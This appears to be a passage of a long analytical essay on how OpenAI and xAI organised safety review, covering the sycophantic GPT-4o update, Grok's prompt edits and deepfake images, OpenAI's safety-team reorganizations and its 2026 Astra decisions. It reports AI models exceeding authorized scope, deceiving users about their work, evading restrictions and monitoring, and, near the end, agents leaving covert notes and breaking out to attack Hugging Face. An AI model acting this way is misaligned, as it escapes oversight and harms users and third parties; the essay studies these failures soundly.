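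There had also been warnings about the earlier versions. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say whether the people who decided on HH a month later knew about the emails. The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use too briefly to explain most of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Still, a team that reviews each update separately can easily miss a problem that builds up over several.

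In its May review, OpenAI promised that behavioral problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It said it would explicitly approve model behavior for each launch, add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce small updates and their known limitations.

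The first of these promises changes the testers' position most, because a doubt like the one about HH can now be grounds for refusing approval. But OpenAI did not say who would give approval or whether the head of the product could overrule the decision. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

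### Model Behavior moves into Post Training

In August 2025, OpenAI moved Model Behavior, the team that had doubted HH, into the larger Post Training team. TechBriefly (2025), summarizing a staff memo seen by the news site TechCrunch, reported that Model Behavior's researchers, about 14 people, would report to Post Training's leader, Max Schwarzer. Joanne Jang, who founded Model Behavior, left it to start a research group called OAI Labs. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes.

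There is a good case for moving Model Behavior into Post Training. In April, the team tried HH as a finished candidate, when the main options were to launch it or not. The problem came from the balance of rewards, which other people had set earlier. Inside Post Training, the same researchers could question a thumbs-up reward before anyone combined it with ten other changes. They could also correct a fault in training instead of only objecting to the result. The Japanese carmakers gained a similar advantage when they let toolmakers see unfinished drawings. OpenAI also described the work as fixing problems in a 2026 job advertisement for personality research in post-training, which listed data, training, evaluations and product changes as possible solutions.

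The argument against moving Model Behavior into Post Training is that Post Training makes the updates. If a former member of Model Behavior thinks a new version is too flattering, she now has to tell the leader whose group built it. If he disagrees, the dispute can end with him, and the executive who approves the launch may never hear about it. The Next Web reported that critics raised the same objection when OpenAI moved its safety teams into research in July 2026.

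Model Behavior had little power even when it reported separately. It objected to HH and was overruled. A team without a veto gives up little by moving closer to the work, and it may gain real authority over choices that it previously saw too late. On balance, the move looks sensible for the quality of ordinary updates but riskier for the rare update that should not go out, unless somebody outside Post Training holds the approval that OpenAI promised in May. A sympathetic manager cannot replace that approval. exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) reported his departure in March 2026, so any personal assurance from him would have lasted about seven months.

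### A few lines in Grok's prompt

The system prompt that OpenAI's staff edited on that Sunday night is ordinary text. Changing it takes minutes and requires no training run, so the model's weights stay the same. The change can still have a large effect because post-training teaches a model to follow instructions. A post-training group can spend months teaching a model to stay calm when users are abusive, and someone at release can then add a line instructing it to match the user's tone.

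At xAI, staff changed Grok's instructions with bad results at least three times in 2025. In February, Grok stopped using sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The chief engineer said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to an xAI statement published by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but this person, whom xAI did not name, bypassed it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, whoever edited the prompt had real authority over what Grok told the public but no formal authority.

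xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so that anyone could comment on them, and to stop employees from changing them without a review. It also said it would set up a team to watch for problems around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. These were sensible measures against a repeat of the May incident.

Two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some code that ran before the Grok account on X received a post. The update accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments, and the old instructions were active for 16 hours before the company switched the account off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI's engineers removed lines one at a time to identify the cause and blamed three, which Willison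 (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce any hatred already in the thread. An editor who read the lines separately might have objected only to the first.

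xAI did test Grok before releases. In its statement it described evaluations of the underlying model, followed by tests of the model together with its prompt. But the July update changed neither the model nor the prompt file, so those tests may never have applied to it. Readers of the published prompt presumably could not see that the old instructions were active either.

Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had added a line to Grok's public prompt over the holiday weekend before the incident, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Unlike the May edit, this one appeared in the published prompt. People outside the company could see it and comment on it, but they could not stop it from going live.

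xAI said that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model. This is probably too generous to the model. Musk himself said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and Czopek thought that its training had likely contributed. A prompt can only bring out behavior that training has left within reach. If three lines about tone are enough to make a chatbot praise Hitler, its earlier training against doing so cannot have been very deep, and a post-training group ought to want to know that as much as the people who write the prompt.

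### The image-editing scandal

The failure that brought in the regulators began in December 2025, when xAI built its image-editing tools into X, the social network it had merged with that March, and let anyone with an account use them. Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the eleven days to 8 January 2026, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

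*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The safety teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters were weak against this material because they mostly looked for copies of known illegal images, and a newly edited photograph would not match one. The danger was also visible outside the company. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, dates the use of Grok for sexual deepfakes on X to the summer of 2025.

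Choices made before the launch also contributed. xAI had originally told staff who label data to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped this rule, according to two people who spoke to the Post. Someone who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress a person. The plaintiffs in a class action allege that xAI did not filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. xAI's first remedies were all restrictions on the released product. It limited image generation to paying users, and X then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such edits in the Grok app.

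xAI did well commercially during this period. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. Musk had been promoting a measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people talk to the chatbot.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It later welcomed X's restrictions but kept investigating, and was still publishing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission also opened an investigation in January, saying the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm". French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*). In December 2026, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as a test of whether Europe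 can enforce its rules on platforms (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Commission's statement is a provisional view at the start of a case, so it carries less weight than a verdict. The investigations may also reveal little about decisions inside xAI, because the duties Ofcom is examining fall on the company that runs X, which must assess and reduce the risks of its service. A regulator could find that X failed in those duties without establishing who at xAI approved the tool.

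### Who works on safety at xAI

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team dealt with major harms such as help with cyberweapons. A small group of senior staff was responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, around the time the image tools arrived on X, and none gave a public reason. *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, a blog post by Intelligibberish, lists their jobs as head of product safety, lead for safety in post-training and reasoning, and lead for personality and model behavior. If that is right, xAI had safety leaders at several stages of the work and lost three of them within weeks.

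Jimmy Ba, xAI's head of research and safety, left shortly after Musk merged the company into SpaceX in early 2026. Besides Ba and another cofounder, at least six researchers had left in the preceding weeks, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to improve "speed of execution". Former employees gave The Verge a different account. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, as Futurism's *Safety Last* reported, and another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

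Musk replied that safety was everyone's job (MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026)). He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team and make the safest cars and rockets. The idea has some merit, because the engineers who write the prompt are better placed to prevent a bad line than a distant reviewer. But Grok's prompt did not have to meet any outside standard comparable to a car's crash tests. Thompson's problem of many hands also applies. Making everybody at xAI responsible did not help X's safety teams when they wanted to raise an alarm, because they needed to know whom to call.

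A lawsuit complicates the view that the trouble came from Musk alone. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about Grok's safety and that the company fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). He warned, among other things, that Grok might give out information about weapons, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). His complaint does not directly blame Musk, and says Musk told the company to follow the law and put proper safety processes in place, according to Gadget Review's *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns*. If Kim is right, his warnings got no further than the managers between him and Musk, whereas the former employees' account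 implies that they would have made no difference even if they had reached the top. These are allegations by people who are in dispute with the company or speaking anonymously, and each account could be right about a different part of what happened.

After the image scandal, xAI tried to recruit more people for its AI safety team and advertised new posts, including one for building systems that detect abuse and threats to children. So xAI still wants specialist safety staff, although Musk's reply implied otherwise. The advertisements don't show how many people it has hired since joining SpaceX, or whether any of them can stop a product launch.

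### Overruled or bypassed

OpenAI's testers examined HH before the launch and said that something was wrong, but the company put more trust in the user trial. The testers would have had more influence if the launch had required their approval, or if they had supported their concern with a sycophancy test score, which is harder to dismiss than a feeling.

The same right would have done little about the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, because xAI already required a review and an employee bypassed it. The company needed a technical control that blocked any change until a second person approved it. In July, it needed that control to cover all code that could add text to the prompt. More safety staff would not have been enough without the control, because reviewers cannot refuse changes they never see.

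The image tools are closer to the GPT-4o case than the prompt changes are, because people warned management and xAI launched anyway. But OpenAI's testers had a place in the launch process, so their doubts came up when the company decided whether to launch. X's safety teams were warning about a product that belonged to another part of the business, and they had to search for someone there to tell.

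## OpenAI's safety teams, from a separate review to a part of research

When X's safety teams wanted to warn someone about Grok, they had trouble finding out whom to call at xAI. OpenAI sets out in a public document who reads the test results, who gives advice and who decides, at least for the most serious risks. The people who produce those results are harder to keep track of, because OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved, divided or moved its safety teams since 2024. In July 2026 it placed them under an executive who is also responsible for research.

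### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's safety framework is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), first published in December 2023. The version in use in the summer of 2026 dates from 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping a beginner create a known biological weapon, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

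Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from different parts of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The group can recommend the release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

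The Safety Advisory Group can therefore only advise. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the leadership to decide without the group's participation so that the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The framework does not restrict whom the chief executive may designate to make the final decision, so in the Thursday launch example, Dana could hand her decision to Marc, who runs the product.

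An advisory group has some advantages over one with a veto. It cannot delay a harmless release because its members are busy or overcautious, and a chief executive who must accept the remaining risk himself can't say later that the experts approved it. But the arrangement only works if somebody can find out what the experts advised. OpenAI has promised to document the group's recommendations and reasoning, to give employees a summary on request (with limits for very sensitive information) and to publish its own reasoning for major releases. An employee could learn that leadership had overruled the group and complain through the company's policy for raising concerns, but the public might never find out, since the company may redact what it publishes.

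The advisers, the leadership and the board committee also rely largely on the same two reports. Sah and Stiglitz's calculation assumed that reviewers judge independently, but here a mistake in one report can mislead all three. The advisers may ask for outside opinions, and OpenAI promises outside testing in some cases if it is available and feasible, but neither is required for every release. So a lot depends on who compiles the reports and whom they answer to. The framework doesn't specify either, so OpenAI could reorganize its safety teams repeatedly without rewriting it.

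The framework also leaves much to judgment when competitors are involved. If another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, keeps them stricter than the competitor's and finds no meaningful increase in the overall risk. The framework mostly does not cover ordinary faults of behavior. For example, it did not cover the GPT-4o update that flattered users, because flattery does not give a model any of the three tracked abilities.

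In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with new laws but still called the existing document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was rewriting that document. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

### The teams that came and went

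| Date | Change | The team's work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment after both of its leaders leave | Research on controlling future AI systems |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness breaks up when its leader resigns | Policy advice for the company and society |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment and moves its seven staff elsewhere | Promoting the company's stated mission |
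| July 2026 | The safety teams come under a vice president of research and safety | Safety training and testing, among other things |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divides the Preparedness team's work by subject, but denies disbanding the team | Assessing catastrophic risks |

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he had been disagreeing with the company's leadership about its core priorities for some time, so the leadership had heard his concern and was not persuaded. Miles Brundage, the head of AGI Readiness, resigned in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for the very capable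 AI it wants to build. The Mission Alignment team lasted about sixteen months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, received the title of "chief futurist". He had left the company by August.

As far as anyone outside the company knows, Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment did not test models before release and had no right to approve them, so breaking up these teams removed no step from the launch process. OpenAI did lose research on long-term problems and several senior people who were willing to disagree with its leaders, which may well have affected the atmosphere in which others decided on launches.

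The changes of July 2026 are closer to that process. Johannes Heidecke had led safety systems since 2024, including the tests for dangerous capabilities. When he left, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. July was therefore one step in a longer shift, which makes comparing OpenAI before and after that month less clear-cut.

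### Whether Preparedness still exists

The Preparedness team had existed since December 2023, the same month as the framework. Its leadership kept changing. Aleksander Mądry moved to another job, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about five months.

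In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Next Web added this response to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

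Despite the denial, both accounts say that separate people are responsible for separate subjects. They differ on whether those people and their staff still form a team. That matters for dangers that involve more than one subject. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without supervision. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist and an expert on autonomous models might each consider their half of the problem manageable.

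Hobday proposed that when specialists are scattered across projects, a company should appoint coordinators who work across all of them. According to OpenAI, Jain has that role. Whether she can fill it depends on details the company has not disclosed, such as how many of the specialists work for her full-time and whether someone on her staff combines their findings before a report goes to the Safety Advisory Group. She was also new to the post. Scandinaro, who might have helped form an overall picture, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

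### An earlier say or an independent one

Chen wrote in his memo that he wanted the July reorganization to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. His reasoning resembles the argument for moving Model Behavior into Post Training in 2025. Safety staff who learn early that a training run will reward the wrong thing can propose a different reward, while those who first see the finished model can only recommend a filter, a delay or a cancellation.

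The Next Web also argued against central safety teams in general, on the grounds that their warnings can be filed without anyone acting on them because the people who assess the models do not build them. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

Critics of the reorganization reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The same objection applied to Model Behavior's move, but here it applies at a more senior level, because Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. If Jain's staff write an unfavorable report on a new model, Glaese can ask for one more test or a milder summary without breaking any rule in the framework. Safety staff can therefore lose influence even though their formal role, which was always advisory, stays the same.

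Much of the disagreement is about why safety staff lose arguments. Chen's arrangement should help them if they lose because they arrive late and know too little about how the model was developed, but it should make things worse if they lose because the person who listens to them also wants the launch. The GPT-4o episode suggests that both can be true in one company, since the testers saw that model late and the company preferred the result of its user trial anyway.

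David Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing models and improving the guardrails when something went wrong. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. His criticism does not clearly favor either a separate safety review or safety work within research.

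The safety staffer who quit OpenAI called his colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the "sprints from one launch to the next" rather than carelessness. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants labs to adopt the layers of backup and slow planning of a nuclear power plant, where one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, and that it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage.

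Robinson's view carries some weight because he saw the evidence for a dozen launches and knew what the company told the public about it. But he wrote more about pace and culture than about reporting lines. If he is right, a safety team with its own executive would also struggle, because it would have the same few days to test each model. Giving safety staff an earlier role, as Chen describes, would help only if they used it to slow the schedule.

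### Five decisions from the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed an unusual number of safety decisions. Most of them restricted a model.

| Decision | Main evidence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model, then restores some of it (reported 20 July) | Misbehavior during monitored use by staff, later a replay of such cases with new safeguards | Unknown |
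| OpenAI treats Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity (7 August) | Several days of internal evaluations, plus expert assessments | Unknown |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and the findings on Astra | Unknown, though the chief executive defended it in public |
| OpenAI judges Astra fit for release (1 September) | Tests of Astra's abilities, refusals and respect for limits | Unknown |
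| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Two evaluations on which it did worse than its predecessor | Unknown, though the head of safety systems explained it |

The entries in the last column are mostly the same because OpenAI nearly always writes "we". Formally, the chief executive or his designate made the decisions that fall under the framework. OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group in its announcements about the long-running model, Astra or the training pause, so it is unknown whether anyone asked the group for a recommendation, or what it recommended.

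OpenAI had designed the long-running model to work alone for very long periods. Staff were using it under monitoring when it began to get around restrictions, which OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged the cases they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account.

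The useful information came from people working with the model, which supports Chen's belief in closeness. But they got it only because the model was already in use. The framework also covers important agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability, so the advisory group may have reviewed this one before anyone used it. OpenAI concluded that its step-by-step approach works, because limited access had exposed faults that no fixed set of tests would have found. Robinson would presumably count this episode among the periodic failures. The pause probably came before Glaese took charge of safety, so neither side of the argument over reporting lines can easily use it as evidence. OpenAI was evidently able to stop using a model without the July reorganization.

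### Astra and the training pause

OpenAI made its announcement on 7 August, the morning after it concluded that Astra might be Critical. It based this conclusion on evaluations from the previous few days and the opinions of experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the advisory group's chair coordinates directly with the leadership, but the company didn't say whether it had used it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a White House official's statement that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release.

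The finding came about a week after the Preparedness team was divided, and it shows that OpenAI could still recognize a dangerous model under the new arrangement. It is less clear that the new arrangement was the reason, because the threshold dated from 2025 and the evaluations may have been run by the same people as in July, using tests they had built on the old team. If dividing the team does harm, the harm should appear later, when someone has to design a test for a danger that doesn't fall under any one subject.

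Astra was also a test of the framework's strictest rule. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" of any model that was Critical in cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before it had such a model. In August it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest. This may have been consistent with the rule, since OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and could regard the new controls as the missing standard. But it was writing the standard while it had a model waiting for release, which gave it a reason to write one that the model could meet.

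On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff secured the research environments and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

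The same announcement contains the most precise rule on who can stop what. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The activity therefore stops if the teams are unsure, as it would under a right to approve, whereas under a veto somebody would have to object. Who reports to whom also matters less, because all three teams receive the alert at once and nobody has to summarize it for a superior first. OpenAI did not explain what happens if the research team is sure that the alarm is false and the safety team is not.

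The training pause is the best support for Chen's view among OpenAI's disclosures that summer. A release gate would not have applied to these runs, and the people who can stop a run and change its environment work in research. A safety executive who also has authority over research can arrange a pause without first persuading another department. But OpenAI paused training after its own models broke into another company, and almost any organization would have stopped to fix its security after that, whatever its reporting lines.

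Axios reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the slowdown fulfilled an old promise to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment. He therefore probably approved it, but his explanation does not show who proposed it or whether anyone argued for a longer one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and said the point of such slowdowns was for companies to give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar.

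It is difficult to judge how OpenAI knew that it had taken enough time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, once the new requirements were in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on the same date, probably in the same run. The public evidence does not show whether the staff had finished the work by then or the company had defined the requirements so that they could.

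On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The evidence of danger was strong, but the evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. In one evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown security flaws and used them in an attack. In another, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other layers of protection would still have to catch about one in twelve requests. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of trials with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did.

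These are real improvements, and OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. But this was the only one of the five decisions that mainly gave permission, and the commercial interest in a favorable result was strongest here. The company built the model, designed most of the published tests and judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable, though it also used outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points). If outsiders could read the advisory group's recommendation, they would learn more from this decision than from the pauses about how independent OpenAI's safety staff are.

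### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorized, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done. The model would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also less lazy than earlier models. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Jain described this as a trade-off, since a model that stops to ask at every obstacle is not much use.

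Like GPT-6.1, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was better in ways users would like but had a fault of character. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o version, whose testers could say only that it felt slightly off, and cancelled GPT-6.1, whose testers had two scores. Between the two decisions, the company had promised that faults such as deception could block a launch, and the cancellation is the clearest sign so far that it kept the promise. It had also moved its safety teams into research, learned from the Hugging Face incident and given its models far more freedom to act on people's computers, which makes a dishonest model more dangerous. Any of these could explain the different outcome, but the scores are the simplest explanation, and they would have helped even if the safety teams had not moved.

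A score that only compares a model with its predecessor can show that the model got worse, but a model just as deceptive as the last version passes. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o when it went back from a flattering version to an earlier one that also flattered users. If OpenAI decided whether to release GPT-6.1 on this comparison alone, the model only had to be no more deceptive than the one already on sale. In principle, the framework requires more. For a model with High or Critical abilities, OpenAI must make a case that the safeguards against the model's own misbehavior are sufficient, and lying to users counts as evidence against one common way of making that case. Jain's published remarks and the press reports don't show whether GPT-6.1 failed this requirement or whether OpenAI cancelled it before the question came up.

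The cancellation also counts against the bluntest version of the critics' argument, that a safety team inside research will not stop a product, because safety results stopped one two months after the reorganization. But nobody has reported that a research or product leader wanted to release GPT-6.1 and was overruled. If everyone agreed that the model was faulty, Jain's independence made no difference. The critics worry about disputes, and when the safety team loses one, outsiders usually can't tell the result from an ordinary launch.

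In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision, which he called "seemingly unilateral", but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. His objection applies whichever executive Jain reports to, because under the framework the final decision always rests with OpenAI's leadership or its board.

### Other pressures on the same decisions

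OpenAI also released models faster in 2026, the year of the reorganization. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, released Sol and Luna later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Frequent releases make it easier to cancel a model, because the previous version is only weeks old and the next is on its way. They also give reviewers less time for each model. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, that shifts real authority to the people who built the model, even if OpenAI cancels more models.

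Pressure had also grown, both from the public and from OpenAI's own staff. Forty-two state attorneys general were investigating the company, and Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to it about agents that acted without permission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, OpenAI would have had to listen to them under either reporting line. Their position may have become less comfortable since. Bot Mutiny noted reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's resignation, and the allegation may be correct, but such dismissals can make other researchers more careful about whom they talk to.

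OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares on the stock market. A listing gives a company reason to launch products on time and to avoid another break-in just before investors read the prospectus, so it could have encouraged both the release of Astra and the cancellation of its successor. It may also have prompted the reorganization. The Next Web described the division of the Preparedness team as part of a streamlining before the listing, in which Altman had told staff to drop what he called side quests. If the listing led to both the new reporting lines and the summer's caution, we can learn little from their sequence about whether moving safety into research made OpenAI more careful.

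## How early warnings were handled before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's caution in August 2026 followed a July incident in which models left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. The company had not yet put its safety teams under a research executive, so the people who saw the earliest signs worked under the older reporting lines.

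### Who knew what, and when

Most of the known dates come from OpenAI itself. On 26 August it published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a 37-page technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the incident | Two employees complain about poor monitoring of models during testing | The two employees and top executives |
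| Late May | An agent exchanges messages with others and reaches the internet, both without permission | An internal team that OpenAI has not identified |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a cybersecurity evaluation and to the agents' messages. They advise that the test can continue | On-call response staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service | Leaders of the response, who don't know about the messages |
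| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI has not said who approved this |
| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown party. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, compare evidence with Hugging Face and discover that its own models were probably responsible | Response staff, then the whole leadership |

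By 5 July, two groups had found what OpenAI calls a message board, a place in its internal systems where agents that should have been working alone left notes for one another. OpenAI writes in the technical report that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. They saw a compromised service and had it rebuilt with tighter access, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents were leaving each other notes again.

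Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, confirmed this in a post that WIRED quoted: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." He added that the investigators' theory that day was very different from what they know now. When WIRED asked why the staff who knew had apparently not told him, a spokesperson repeated that an earlier response would have been possible with hindsight.

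The silence after 27 June is harder to explain than the silence after May. The team that saw the messages in May may have had no regular contact with Stuckey's staff. But the people on call in June and the leaders of the July response all handled security alerts, and the two events were only eight days apart. Perhaps the on-call staff closed the matter as an oddity of one test and nobody looked it up again.

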